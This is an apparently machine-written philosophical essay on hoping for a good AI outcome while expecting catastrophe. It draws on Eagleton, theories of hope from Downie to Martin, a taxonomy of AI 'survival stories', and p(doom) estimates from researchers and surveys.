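# Hope without optimism as a stance toward AI catastrophe

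## What it means to hope for a good AI outcome without expecting one

Hope without optimism means hoping for an outcome while thinking it unlikely. The phrase is the title of a 2015 book by the British literary critic Terry Eagleton, whose examples come mostly from politics and religion. The stance also fits some people in AI safety who think very powerful AI will probably destroy humanity or push it permanently aside, but who say they hope it won't and act on that hope.

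A safety researcher who gives a good AI outcome a 5% chance expects catastrophe, but she can still hope for the good outcome and continue her experiments. A colleague might ask what the hope is for, since wishing doesn't change the odds, or whether she is quietly treating the 5% as a higher chance. Whether she can answer these questions, and so whether she can hope rationally, depends partly on what hope is, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that.

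### Credence, optimism and hope

A credence is how probable a person thinks something is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The researcher's credence in a good AI outcome, in which humanity survives the arrival of very powerful AI and keeps a future worth having, is 0.05. People in the field more often quote p(doom), their credence that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. The two numbers need not add up to 1, since humanity could avoid destruction and permanent disempowerment and still end up with a future that nobody would choose. The researcher thinks this is unlikely, so her p(doom) is close to 0.95.

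The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) defines optimism as desiring an outcome and believing either that it will probably happen or that its chances are better than other people judge them to be from the evidence. The researcher falls far short of the first definition. Whether she meets the second depends on whom she is compared with. She would be an optimist among people who put the chance of a good outcome at 1%, but not among AI researchers at large, most of whom think catastrophe far less likely than she does. Pessimism, the counterpart of the first kind of optimism, is desiring an outcome while believing it less likely than not. She is a pessimist in this sense, but that describes only her beliefs and doesn't determine her mood or conduct.

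Hope doesn't obviously have such a threshold. People hope for remissions that their doctors have told them not to expect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a miraculous cure as its example of something a person can hope for without optimism. On the standard account, to hope for something is to desire it and to believe it is possible but not certain, and a 5% chance meets that condition. Many philosophers think hope also requires some emotional engagement with the outcome. The researcher seems to have that too, since she thinks about how things could go well and a promising result cheers her up.

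The same credence is compatible with despair and with resignation. Suppose two of her colleagues also say 5%. One despairs. He still badly wants the good outcome and thinks it possible, but he has given up on it in feeling, attention or action. He can't bear to think about it, has stopped reading the papers and has let his project drift. The other is resigned. She has accepted the likely end and would be glad to be wrong, but she no longer strains after the good outcome or suffers over it. Continuing to work doesn't distinguish hope from despair or resignation either, because a person can keep working from duty, for the salary, or because the stakes make even a small chance worth pursuing (some people in the field recommend acting without hope altogether).

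### Eagleton's argument

Eagleton objects that optimists, as he uses the word, expect things to turn out well because of their temperament, whatever the situation. Prospect's *Book Review* (2015) summarizes his view of the optimist as someone "congenitally disposed" to think that things can only get better. In a passage quoted in Shelf Awareness' *Hope Without Optimism* (2015), he finds about as much rational force in the advice to look on the bright side as in the advice to part one's hair in the middle. He objects to pessimism too. According to the publisher's description of *Hope without Optimism* on Apple Books, both attitudes reflect temperament where there ought to be discernment. If a researcher can't say why she gives a good AI outcome 5% and not 50%, her pessimism is no better founded than the cheerfulness she distrusts.

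The argument is also political. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Hope without Optimism by Terry Eagleton*, the optimist trusts the future because he believes the present is basically sound, so he has little reason to want it changed. If he also believes in a law of steady improvement, he has little reason to make an effort either. An example of such a belief would be confidence that engineers always make new technologies safe in the end and will do so with AI.

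Hope is different because it has to fit the facts. Prospect quotes Eagleton as saying that "authentic hope" "needs to be underpinned by reasons." He compares hope to intention. A person can want something he knows to be impossible, but he can't intend to turn into a pig tomorrow, and Eagleton thinks he can't hope to either. Hope also doesn't require ignoring how badly things may go. Eagleton admires what he calls tragic hope, and he holds that a person's life spent pursuing justice is creditable even if he fails to achieve it.

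The reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books noticed that Eagleton criticizes optimism in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Eagleton describes it as a default setting that isn't based on analysis, but he also condemns it for its theory of history, in which progress is inevitable. The reviewer suggests saying instead that optimists do look at the evidence but fail to take proper account of it.

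The repair seems right, but it means Eagleton's argument covers fewer optimists. Someone who has studied the question for years and puts the chance of a good AI outcome at 90% is an optimist by the encyclopedia's definition, yet his argument doesn't apply to her. He argues against confidence without grounds and holds that hope doesn't require confidence, but neither point shows that optimism about AI is mistaken.

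He also leaves it unclear what the reasons for hope are supposed to be reasons for. Reasons to think a good outcome is merely possible are easy to find, but reasons to think it probable would make the researcher an optimist. Between those two, she can look for a reason to think there is some particular way for things to go well, which requires her to say what the ways are.

### What there is to hope for

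The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, supply a list. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives into the far future, at least one of these premises is false. A "survival story" is a way for one of them to fail, and the paper examines four:

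- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful systems exist, and people can reliably detect and disable any that have the goal of destroying humanity.

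A plateau can count as a good AI outcome if the future is otherwise worth having. In the two plateau stories, very powerful AI never arrives, so strictly speaking there is no arrival to survive, but it would be pedantic to tell the researcher that this isn't what she hoped for.

The stories face different obstacles. Anyone who counts on a technical plateau has to explain why progress would stop when so much talent and money is going into continuing it. Cappelen and colleagues, in a reply to their critics, challenge the alignment story with the worry that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. The stories also call for different work. A ban needs politicians and treaties, while oversight needs tools for catching a dangerous system and shutting it down. People can hope that a scientific barrier exists, but they can't do anything to create one.

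The taxonomy also gives a way to calculate p(doom), and Cappelen and colleagues use it to produce rough estimates. Doom requires every story to fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the four stories in the order above, and ¬ for "fails":

P(doom) = P(¬T) × P(¬C | ¬T) × P(¬A | ¬T, ¬C) × P(¬O | ¬T, ¬C, ¬A)

Each factor after the first is the probability that a story fails given that the earlier ones have failed. These failures may be correlated. A world that can't agree on a ban may also do too little oversight, and then the last factor is higher than it would be if the failures were independent.

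Modest differences in the probabilities given to each story produce large differences in p(doom). Suppose someone gives each story an even chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed. Her p(doom) is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If she gives each story one chance in ten, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. To reach 95%, the researcher has to give each story only about 1.3%, or give about 5% to one and nothing to the others. Those are severe judgments, and her colleagues can fairly ask her to defend each one.

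The method will overstate the danger if the list leaves out a way of surviving. A war that wrecked the world's chip factories could hold AI back with no scientific barrier and no ban. (Nobody would call that a good outcome, so survival can't be all that the researcher is hoping for.)

Breaking up the 5% like this helps her meet Eagleton's demand for reasons. If she assigns most of it to oversight, for example, she can point to the experiments that make her think oversight might work, and she knows which results would raise or lower her credence. If she spreads it thinly over all four because she is reluctant to write zero anywhere, she has much less to point to, even though the total is still 5%.

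### Who expects catastrophe

Public estimates of the danger multiplied in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon had trained models there and at its rival OpenAI, and he wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. According to an opinion column in The Irish Times, he put the probability at about 10% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed, though it is unclear from the column whether Amodei was endorsing the number or the general alarm. The columnist doesn't believe the prediction and thinks such talk helps AI companies raise money.

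A better documented estimate from the same week comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) and *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (International Business Times) both report his post, which put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize and did much to found the current approach to AI, then told the BBC that 10% in a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times).

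Some insiders give higher figures. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) collects several of them in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, with no time limit given. Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. He says he would quit if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to interviews summarised in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

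Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) vary even more widely, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is listed at over 95%, Dan Hendrycks at over 80% and Amodei at 10–25%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because some people mean extinction while others include permanent disempowerment, and a person's estimate for one decade will be lower than their estimate for all time.

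Surveys are less vivid, but they don't depend on who chooses to speak up. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Its main question on catastrophe, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes it from the 2023 round, was how probable it is that AI progress will end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer in the new round was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In 2023 they were 5% and 16.2%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

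About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, leaving 1,580 for analysis, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Even so, the sample is a better guide to the field than an audience at a talk on AI risk. The audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the talk began.

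Other surveys found less concern. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. It also mentions a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. Neither result contradicts AI Impacts' figures, because a person can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more, day to day, about something else.

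Most of these estimates are lower than the researcher's 95%. The median respondent gives humanity a 90% chance of avoiding both extinction and disempowerment. If that respondent also wants a good AI outcome and thinks avoiding both would probably lead to one, he is an optimist in the encyclopedia's sense, however worried he may be. So is Hubinger, if his credence over the longer run stays near 10%. People in this position still have to decide how much to do to reduce a serious risk, but because they expect a good outcome, they don't have to explain how they can hope for one without expecting it.

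That problem faces people who put the probability of catastrophe above 50%, such as Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and Hendrycks. Irving is roughly at 50%. Williams could fall on either side, since his 70% estimate assumes that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. He may well be optimistic about a world that does slow down, in which case he would first have to hope for the slowdown.

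## Hope as desire plus belief that the outcome is possible

On the standard account, the researcher who gives a good AI outcome a 5% chance can hope for it as long as she wants it. Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this account in 1651, when he defined hope as appetite "with an opinion of attaining". Two papers from the 1960s gave it the form philosophers now discuss.

R. S. Downie (1963), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two conditions for hope that are each necessary and together sufficient. The hoper must desire the object, and the object must fall within a range of physical possibility that includes the improbable but excludes the certain and the merely logically possible. J. P. Day (1969) holds that a person hopes for something if and only if he wishes for it and thinks it has "some degree of probability, however small".

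### Why there is no minimum probability

In terms of credence, the account comes to this:

S hopes that p if and only if S desires that p and 0 < C(p) < 1,

where C(p) is S's credence in p. The lower bound separates hoping from wishing. Milona, in *Finding Hope*, gives the example of riding a magical dragon across the Milky Way, which he may wish to do but can't hope to do, because he thinks it impossible. The upper bound separates hoping from counting on something, such as tomorrow's sunrise.

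Neither distinction requires a minimum probability above zero. Anyone who proposed a minimum of 1% would have to explain why a patient who longs for remission and has a 0.9% chance of it is only wishing, and any other figure would raise the same problem. According to the encyclopedia, only one modern view, J. M. O. Wheatley's from 1958, rules out hope for extremely improbable things. Descartes was also stricter. He thought hope included a disposition to see the outcome as likely, and if he was right, the researcher can't hope at 5%.

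Suppose three people want a good AI outcome equally and put its probability at 50%, 5% and 0.1%. On the standard account all three hope, although the second and third are pessimists. The third person's hope needn't be weaker than the others'. Credence determines whether a person who wants the outcome hopes for it, but according to Chignell (2022), in *The Focus Theory of Hope*, the intensity of a hope depends largely on how powerful the desire is. Someone who gives the outcome a 0.1% chance but can think of nothing else may hope more intensely than someone who gives it 50% and would be mildly pleased.

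Suppose someone hopes for a technical plateau, but no scientific barrier to very powerful AI exists. Then it isn't physically possible for such a barrier to save anyone, so on a literal reading of Downie's condition she isn't hoping at all. That seems wrong, since she has no way of knowing that the barrier doesn't exist. In another sentence, which Dentsoras (2026) quotes, Downie requires only that the hoper believe the outcome lies within a range of probabilities that includes the improbable. This version, like Day's, depends on what the hoper thinks. It also allows hopes about how things already are, so a person can hope that a barrier exists today as long as she is unsure whether it does.

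The account also helps the researcher answer the colleague who suspects her of rounding 5% up. Her hope combines a desire with a credence, and the desire doesn't have to change the credence. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed, met the same suspicion after posting some reasons for hope. A reader asked for a second list, of the truths left out because they didn't encourage hope. The contributor denied having written the post that way, called a 95% chance of human extinction within their own lifetime credible and awful, and described hope as an "attitude to the facts, not a claim about the facts".

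The contributor found a 95% chance of doom credible, but their own rough estimate was about 80%, and that was for a world in which nobody attempted alignment. They also put the chance of having good enough interpretability tools (tools for working out what goes on inside an AI system) by the time people need them at somewhere between 0 and 40%. They made one factual claim about doom, which was that nobody is justified in being highly confident that it is nearly certain. The hope was supposed to be separate from all of these estimates. If hope is an attitude to the facts, two people could agree on the facts and differ in their attitude.

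### Two researchers with the same credence

The researcher's despairing colleague also gives a good AI outcome 5%, and he wants it as badly as she does. Their case makes trouble for the standard account:

1. The two researchers have the same credence, above 0 and below 1, and equally strong desires.
2. She hopes for the good outcome and he despairs of it.
3. Nobody can hope for something and despair of it at the same time, though people waver between the two.
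4. If the standard account is right, anyone with this credence and this desire hopes, so he hopes.
5. But he despairs, so he doesn't hope. The two conditions are therefore not sufficient.

Meirav (2009), in *The Nature of Hope*, made this objection to the traditional accounts and some attempts to improve on them. In one of his examples, which Milona quotes, a man comes home full of hope with a lottery ticket. His wife wants the money as much as he does and agrees that the chance is one in a hundred thousand, but she looks at him with amused indifference. Philosophers also discuss Andy and Red, the prisoners in the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. In their version, both men long equally to escape and think it possible but unlikely, yet Andy hopes while Red despairs.

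The wife hardly seems to be in despair, but the objection requires only someone who doesn't hope for an outcome despite desiring it and believing it possible. The researcher's resigned colleague may be another such person.

A defender of the standard account could reject the first step. Milona points out that a desire can be strong in how much it moves a person to act, how much of his attention it takes up, or how it feels. The despairing colleague neglects his work and his reading, so his desire looks weaker than the researcher's in the first two ways, and the standard account could still explain the difference between the two people.

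This reply works for some despairing people, but probably not for all. A man can want a reconciliation with his brother so badly that he can't bring himself to phone. It would be odd to tell him he wants it less than a man who phones his brother every week.

### What the hopeful researcher has and her colleague lacks

Meirav thinks the difference lies in how people regard an external factor that they take the outcome to depend on, such as nature, fate or God. They hope if they regard it as good and despair if they don't. Milona illustrates this with two sailors. One thinks the gods are on her side and hopes to survive the voyage. The other thinks the weather and the gods are against him or indifferent, and he doesn't hope, even if he rates his chances as highly as she does. Of the two researchers, the one who hopes would see governments, AI companies and fellow scientists as helping, while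 the other would see them as indifferent or hostile.

Some despairing people do talk this way about the AI industry. But the researcher could think every company reckless and every government inattentive, and still hope that they reach a treaty by accident. Milona makes the same point about a person who hopes that a thoroughly corrupt political system will somehow produce a good result. The reverse also happens. In a case from the philosopher Adrienne Martin, a job-seeker has help from her family and various social programmes but despairs anyway. Meirav's account also fits poorly with hopes that depend on luck. The researcher can hope for a scientific barrier without thinking that the laws of nature are on her side.

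Chignell attributes the difference to attention. He keeps desire and a weak form of the possibility condition, and adds that a hoper is disposed to focus on the outcome "under the aspect of unswamped possibility". The possibility is unswamped for a person as long as the fact that the outcome could happen tends to stand out in her mind at least as much as anything that counts against it, such as its improbability or its risks. Andy and Red could both report a one-in-a-million chance of escape, but Andy would stress that it is possible and Red would stress the odds. Likewise, the researcher and her colleague both see a 5% chance, but she focuses on the fact that it could happen, while her colleague focuses on how unlikely it is.

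On this theory, having hope depends on a disposition, so a person can have a bad day without losing hope. Red may briefly dwell on freedom while he talks to Andy, and in Chignell's terms he is then hoping even though he doesn't have hope.

The theory fits the pair well, but it is harder to apply to the researcher's working life. Someone who tests methods of oversight spends her days studying how they fail. If her hope depended on where her attention usually goes, she would despair during working hours. Chignell answers with the example of a father who hopes his children will live to eighty but who almost always thinks about it when something threatens their future, such as climate change. The father still hopes, because he is disposed to focus on their long lives as possible, even if events keep preventing him from doing so. But it is then unclear which circumstances reveal a person's disposition,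 and Chignell concedes that this is tricky.

It is also unclear whether attention explains hope or only accompanies it. If the colleague dwells on the 95% because he has lost hope, his focus doesn't explain the loss. Rioux (2021), in *Hope: Conceptual and Normative Issues*, raises a related worry about other theories that rely on attention and imagination. Desire already directs both, so these theories may only describe desire in more detail. Chignell replies that one desire can persist while the focus changes. This is more plausible than the researcher acquiring a new desire whenever her mood shifts. His theory also gives the colleague something to try, since people can often control what they dwell on, and Chignell thinks that doing so can slowly change what they hope for.

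The philosopher Jack Kwong thinks that to hope for an outcome, a person must see a way to it and regard that way as a genuine possibility, one she can pursue in action or at least in thought. The researcher meets this condition if she can say how oversight might work. Her colleague may have only a probability estimate, with no idea of how the outcome could come about.

But suppose he lists the same survival stories, gives each the same probability, and despairs. Kwong would have to say that the despairing person doesn't regard any of these ways as genuine possibilities. "Genuine" can't mean more probable, since the two agree on every probability. If it means that the route through oversight motivates her but not him, it restates the difference Kwong set out to explain.

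Hope can also return before a person sees any route to the outcome. A scientist whom the colleague trusts might tell him that her laboratory has a result that could make oversight work, but that she can't discuss it yet. He could then go home hopeful without knowing what the result is. Finding a route is often a good way to recover hope, but it doesn't seem to be part of what hope is.

Milona thinks the standard account needs only a small repair. The belief that the outcome is possible must directly shape the desire, not just accompany it. He calls the mental states that directly shape a desire its cognitive base. In his example, Cynthia wants a slice of pie at a restaurant and takes it for granted that she will get one. When she learns that the kitchen often runs out late in the evening, her desire turns into a hope, and she flags down the waiter before other diners can order the last slice.

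Milona thinks that in despair, the desire no longer responds to the belief that the outcome is possible. The colleague would still say that a good AI outcome is possible, but his desire responds instead to his belief that it won't happen, leaving him with a mere wish. He resembles Milona's sports fan, who concedes that her team has a chance but is so sure it will lose that she can't be bothered to watch.

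Despair may not require the belief that the outcome won't happen. Rioux objects that a person can despair of something while being agnostic about whether it will happen. This is easiest to see at higher credences. Someone who gives a good AI outcome a 50% chance isn't justified in believing that it won't happen, and may not believe it, but could still despair.

Chignell raises a different objection, that someone can meet Milona's conditions for hope and still despair. Red wants above all to escape, and this desire leads him to watch Andy dig month after month, as one would if escape might really happen, yet he despairs. There could easily be people like Red in AI safety. Suppose the colleague had kept working because he wants humanity to survive and because a 5% chance of something so valuable is worth a great deal of effort. His belief that survival is possible would then guide his desire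 and conduct, and he could still despair. Milona could reply that such a man really works from duty. That is true of some people, but there is no reason to think it is true of everyone who works this way.

Williams (2013), in *The Agent‐Relative Probability Threshold of Hope*, defends the standard account differently. She argues that Meirav's examples rest on an unquestioned assumption, and her title suggests that the probability a person needs to hope varies from one person to another. If a 5% chance is enough for the researcher but not for her colleague, the account needs no third ingredient. But then something must explain why his threshold is higher. If it rose on the day he despaired, it looks like another way of describing his despair.

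Other philosophers have stopped looking for something to add to desire and belief. The encyclopedia mentions Segal and Textor, who treat hope as a primitive mental state that we can identify by its role in a person's mind but can't break down into parts.

Of these theories, Chignell's seems to fit the two researchers best, although it doesn't explain why their attention differs. On any of the theories, the researcher can hope without giving the good outcome a higher probability than her colleague does.

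### When a long shot is worth hoping for

The despair objection concerns whether someone hopes, which is separate from whether she ought to. Chignell illustrates the difference with a woman who can't get rid of her desire to hurt people and sees that she could act on it. It makes little sense to tell her to stop wanting to hurt people, but it does make sense to tell her that she shouldn't hope to. Similarly, a safety researcher might, on a bad day, want an AI accident serious enough to prove her right. She may be unable to help wanting it, but she can keep the victims in mind and refuse to hope for it.

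Nobody thinks it wrong to want a good AI outcome, so the debate is over how likely that outcome must be for hope to be reasonable. The most permissive view is that possibility is enough. According to the encyclopedia, Kant thought experience permits hope as long as there is no proof to the contrary. Rioux describes modest evidential requirements: the hoper needs good grounds for thinking the outcome possible, and her confidence should match what she knows. Someone whose evidence supports a 5% or even a 0.1% chance of a good outcome can meet both.

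Chignell accepts hope at very long odds but warns about its practical effects. A consuming hope of winning the lottery is likely to make a person poor, and a beginner's fervent hope of getting down an expert ski slope may leave him paralysed. But the very ill may benefit greatly from a fervent hope of survival. Judging by practical effects, the researcher can occasionally hope for a technical plateau, even if she gives it one chance in a thousand. She would be foolish to spend her weeks hoping for it instead of working on oversight.

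Milona defends hopes for extremely unlikely ideals, such as a racially just society, on similar grounds. Such a hope can be patient, meaning that it stays in the background for long periods and comes forward when an opportunity appears. It can exist alongside grief, and it encourages smaller hopes, such as for fairer voting rules. A person who gives a good AI outcome a 0.1% chance could hope in this way too. She might feel mostly sadness for months, then stay up late drafting comments when a government proposes talks on AI.

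Darrel Moellendorf (2020) thinks hope requires better odds than bare possibility. In *Hope and Reasons*, he gives the example of someone who hopes that Angela Merkel will become president of the United States. The constitution excludes her because she isn't a natural-born citizen. Americans could amend it, so her presidency is possible, but he considers the chance too small to justify the hope. He does think it is reasonable to hope that a woman will one day be president.

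He derives two conditions from such cases. The outcome must in fact be likely enough, and the hoper's evidence must be good enough. He gives no figure for either, and he thinks the required level depends partly on how much the hoper could lose by hoping. A patient who hopes for a cure may lose little, so her threshold can be low. A campaign that hopes for total victory may adopt a strategy that ends in a crushing defeat, so its threshold should be higher. He also worries about activists who turn down modest reforms they could get, because they are planning for a much better and much less likely change. An AI campaigner who opposed a law on safety testing because she was hoping for a worldwide ban would be an example.

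This makes Moellendorf's requirement less strict than it first appears. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a hope is unwarranted, because hope has real benefits, including relief from anxiety. If the researcher's hope has few downsides for her and her 5% estimate is well supported, he gives her no reason to abandon it. Even a 0.1% chance might be enough. His example of Merkel doesn't settle either case, since most people would put her chances far below one in a thousand.

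He also considers whether hope could ever be a duty, using two imaginary actions:

| | Benefit | Opportunity cost | Chance of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 100 | 20 | 0.3 | (100 − 20) × 0.3 = 24 |
| Action B | 20 | 2 | 0.7 | (20 − 2) × 0.7 = 12.6 |

Option A is the better choice, but a person might avoid it because it will probably fail. If she needs hope in order to act, she ought to hope, but only as a remedy for her own irrationality. Moellendorf thinks this is the only case in which anyone is required to hope.

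His figures subtract the cost only when the action succeeds, an assumption that matters for long shots. If she incurs it either way, A is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, and B is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12. Hope would then push her towards the worse option. Most of what people give up to work on AI safety, such as other careers, is lost whether or not humanity survives.

Katie Stockdale is stricter about the odds. Milona reports that in a 2017 paper on racial injustice, she holds that hopes for extremely unlikely outcomes are irrational because the outcomes are so unlikely. She describes bitterness as a more or less hopeless anger and thinks it is often justified, which means that losing hope can be justified too. Her later work with Milona, as summarised by Rioux, allows for differences of degree. A hope for something worthwhile can still be too strong if the odds aren't "encouraging".

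Milona answers the argument from bitterness by saying that bitter people may be pessimistic without being hopeless. That would explain why some of them keep trying to persuade those who wronged them. People who are furious with the AI companies but keep writing to them also seem to be pessimistic but not hopeless.

It is hard to say how high Stockdale would require the odds to be. Chignell mentions Carl-Johan Palmqvist, who thinks a one-in-a-million chance is too remote for hope and changes the prisoners' odds of escape to one in twenty, the same as the researcher's 5%. Chignell sees no reason for the change, since people hope for things they consider less likely than that. He seems to be right that people do this. Someone who defends a minimum can still say they shouldn't, but then has to explain what is wrong with a well-informed hope that does no harm.

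Another norm sets no probability threshold. The encyclopedia attributes to Andy Mueller the idea that hoping for something is irrational if you know it won't happen. Matthew Benton's work, which Rioux cites, draws on how people talk. "I hope she comes, but I know she won't" sounds wrong, while "I hope she comes, but she probably won't" sounds fine. Knowing that something won't happen is different from giving it a very low credence. Before the draw, someone with a lottery ticket may be 99.999% sure that it will lose, but many philosophers would deny that he knows it. This norm therefore allows him to hope, and it allows the researcher to hope unless she knows that humanity is doomed.

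### Someone certain of doom

Few people claim to be certain of AI catastrophe. Even Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate leaves up to a 0.1% chance of a good outcome, which is enough for hope on Day's definition. Someone who wants a good outcome but gives it no chance at all has the desire but not the belief that hope requires on that definition.

On Day's account she can't hope, only wish, because her credence is 0. Wishing doesn't break any rule of rationality, and telling her to be more hopeful would be useless unless it changed her mind about the odds.

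Chignell's theory is slightly more permissive. He requires only that a hoper not be certain that the outcome is metaphysically impossible, meaning that it couldn't happen even by a miracle. He chose this weak requirement because people hope for miracles that they believe violate the laws of nature. The colleague is certain that a good outcome won't happen, but she may admit that it could have. However, he also describes the hoper as focusing on the outcome "as probable to a non-zero degree". To hope in this sense, she would have to focus on a good future as having some chance while being certain that it has none. Perhaps people can do this, but their attitudes would conflict.

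For Moellendorf, what the colleague may hope for depends on the real chance of the outcome and the evidence available to her, not on her certainty. If the evidence gives a good AI outcome a reasonable chance, she may hope for it, and her credence is mistaken. She wouldn't be at fault for not hoping, but if she told the researcher to stop, she would have to show that the odds are too low. Stockdale would presumably think the colleague right to give up hope if the odds really are that bad.

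The knowledge norm forbids her to hope only if she knows that doom is coming. Feeling certain isn't enough for knowledge; her belief must also be true, and she must have good grounds for it. Informed estimates of catastrophe differ so widely that it is hard to see how anyone could know whether it is coming. But she thinks she knows, so "I know we are all going to die, but I hope we won't" will sound as wrong to her as to anyone else. She has to admit that she might be mistaken before she can hope without contradicting herself.

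## Hope as permission to plan around unlikely success

On the standard account, to hope for something is to want it and think it possible, so the researcher hopes for a good AI outcome in the same way she hopes for a dry weekend. Some philosophers accept this account of the weekend hope but think it leaves out what matters about her hope for AI, which gets her back to work after a year of failed experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the substantial-hope objection. Wanting something and thinking it possible don't seem to explain how hope sustains people in hard circumstances, particularly when success is unlikely.

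This objection compares two people who both hope, one of whom relies on that hope much more, whereas the despair objection compared someone who hopes with someone who doesn't. In *How We Hope* (2013), Adrienne Martin answers it by arguing that to hope for something is partly to treat certain plans, feelings and imaginings as justified.

### Two patients in a cancer trial

*A Perceptual Theory of Hope* (Milona and Stockdale, 2018) reports that Martin based her main example on her meetings with patients in clinical trials. Alan and Bess both have terminal cancer and have run out of standard treatments. Each joins an early-phase drug trial, knowing that the drug has less than a 1% chance of helping them, and each badly wants a miracle cure. Alan hopes for one, but he stresses how unlikely it is and says he joined mainly to help future patients. Bess says that the chance of a cure keeps her going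 and is her main reason for joining. Martin describes Bess as "hoping against hope" and thinks her hope is stronger than Alan's.

As with the two researchers, the credences and desires are equal, so they don't explain the difference. In her review of *How We Hope*, Fredericks (2016) contrasts a person like Bess, who says that a cure is unlikely but possible, with a person like Alan, who says that it is possible but unlikely.

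A defender of the standard account can again deny that the desires are equal, since, as Rioux points out, Alan and Bess imagine and attend to very different things. Even if the desires do differ, Martin's account addresses what Bess may reasonably do about a 1% chance, which the standard account leaves open.

### The two added elements

Martin keeps desire and belief in possibility, and adds two elements. Blöser and Stahl (2017), in *Fundamental Hope and Practical Identity*, set them out as follows:

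- The hoper treats the odds as permitting the activities characteristic of hope.
- She treats her attraction to the outcome, or the features that make it attractive, as a practical reason to engage in those activities.

Permission to do something is different from a reason to do it. A fishing license allows a man to fish without giving him any reason to. Likewise, Bess's reason to picture herself at a grandchild's wedding is that she wants to be there, not that she has a 1% chance. The 1% matters only because she thinks odds like that don't rule such thoughts out.

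Martin calls her view the incorporation thesis because the hoper incorporates a desire into her reasons for acting. The idea comes from Kant. A smoker who is trying to quit can crave a cigarette without counting the craving as a reason to buy a packet. According to Fredericks, Martin's theory of hope depends on her view that people have two separate sources of motivation, attraction and judgment about reasons. Philosophers who think that all motivation comes from desire, or that it all comes from judgment, will therefore reject the theory.

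The hopeful activities include planning for the outcome, fantasizing about it and feeling anticipation. In Fredericks's own example, she hopes that *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court's ruling on political spending, will be overturned, so she might judge that she has good enough reason to enjoy imagining that day and to spend time planning how to bring it about. The AI researcher could do the same with a treaty on AI.

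Martin also uses these activities to explain how hope sustains people. In *Hopes and Dreams* (2010), she argues that hope motivates people as any endorsed desire does, with no special force of its own, but that some ways of expressing it, such as fantasizing, have a further effect. According to Erica Stonestreet's review of *How We Hope*, a person who thinks her fantasies are justified is likely to keep having them, and they can then affect her sense of what she can do and the goals she sets. They can also help her notice details she had missed. While imagining how a treaty would work, the researcher might notice that inspectors would need a measuring tool that nobody has built, and decide to build it. Or she might notice something that makes the treaty less appealing.

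This answer to the substantial-hope objection is fairly modest, since it makes hope's benefits depend on what a person imagines and what she does next. Martin accepts this, and she criticizes the visualization exercises that some career advisers recommend as a way to get what one hopes for. A researcher who imagines winning a prize, for example, probably doesn't improve her chances of winning it. Fredericks reports that Martin's criticism draws on psychological research.

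### What the permission doesn't cover

Bess can hope as strongly as she does and still believe that the drug will almost certainly fail her. Martin holds that a powerful hope is rational only if it doesn't lead the person to adjust her probabilities irrationally.

Bess also isn't entitled to simply count on a cure. Martin noticed that patients like her grant that the chance is one in a thousand and then add "but it is possible!", without asking the listener to ignore the odds. They tend to hope for the best and plan for the worst, so Martin rejects Philip Pettit's view that substantial hope means acting as if success were likely. Bess, for example, can plan a trip for next summer and also write a will.

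According to Blöser and Stahl, Martin holds that people who plan for a hoped-for outcome usually have a backup plan. She doesn't make having one part of the definition of hope, and whether people need one depends on her standard for judging hopes.

### Judging a hope by the person's ends

Martin judges the parts of hope by different standards. No norm governs mere attraction, since people can't directly reason themselves into or out of it. A credence should fit the evidence. The two added elements should fit with and promote the person's "rational scheme of ends", meaning her reasonably coherent set of goals.

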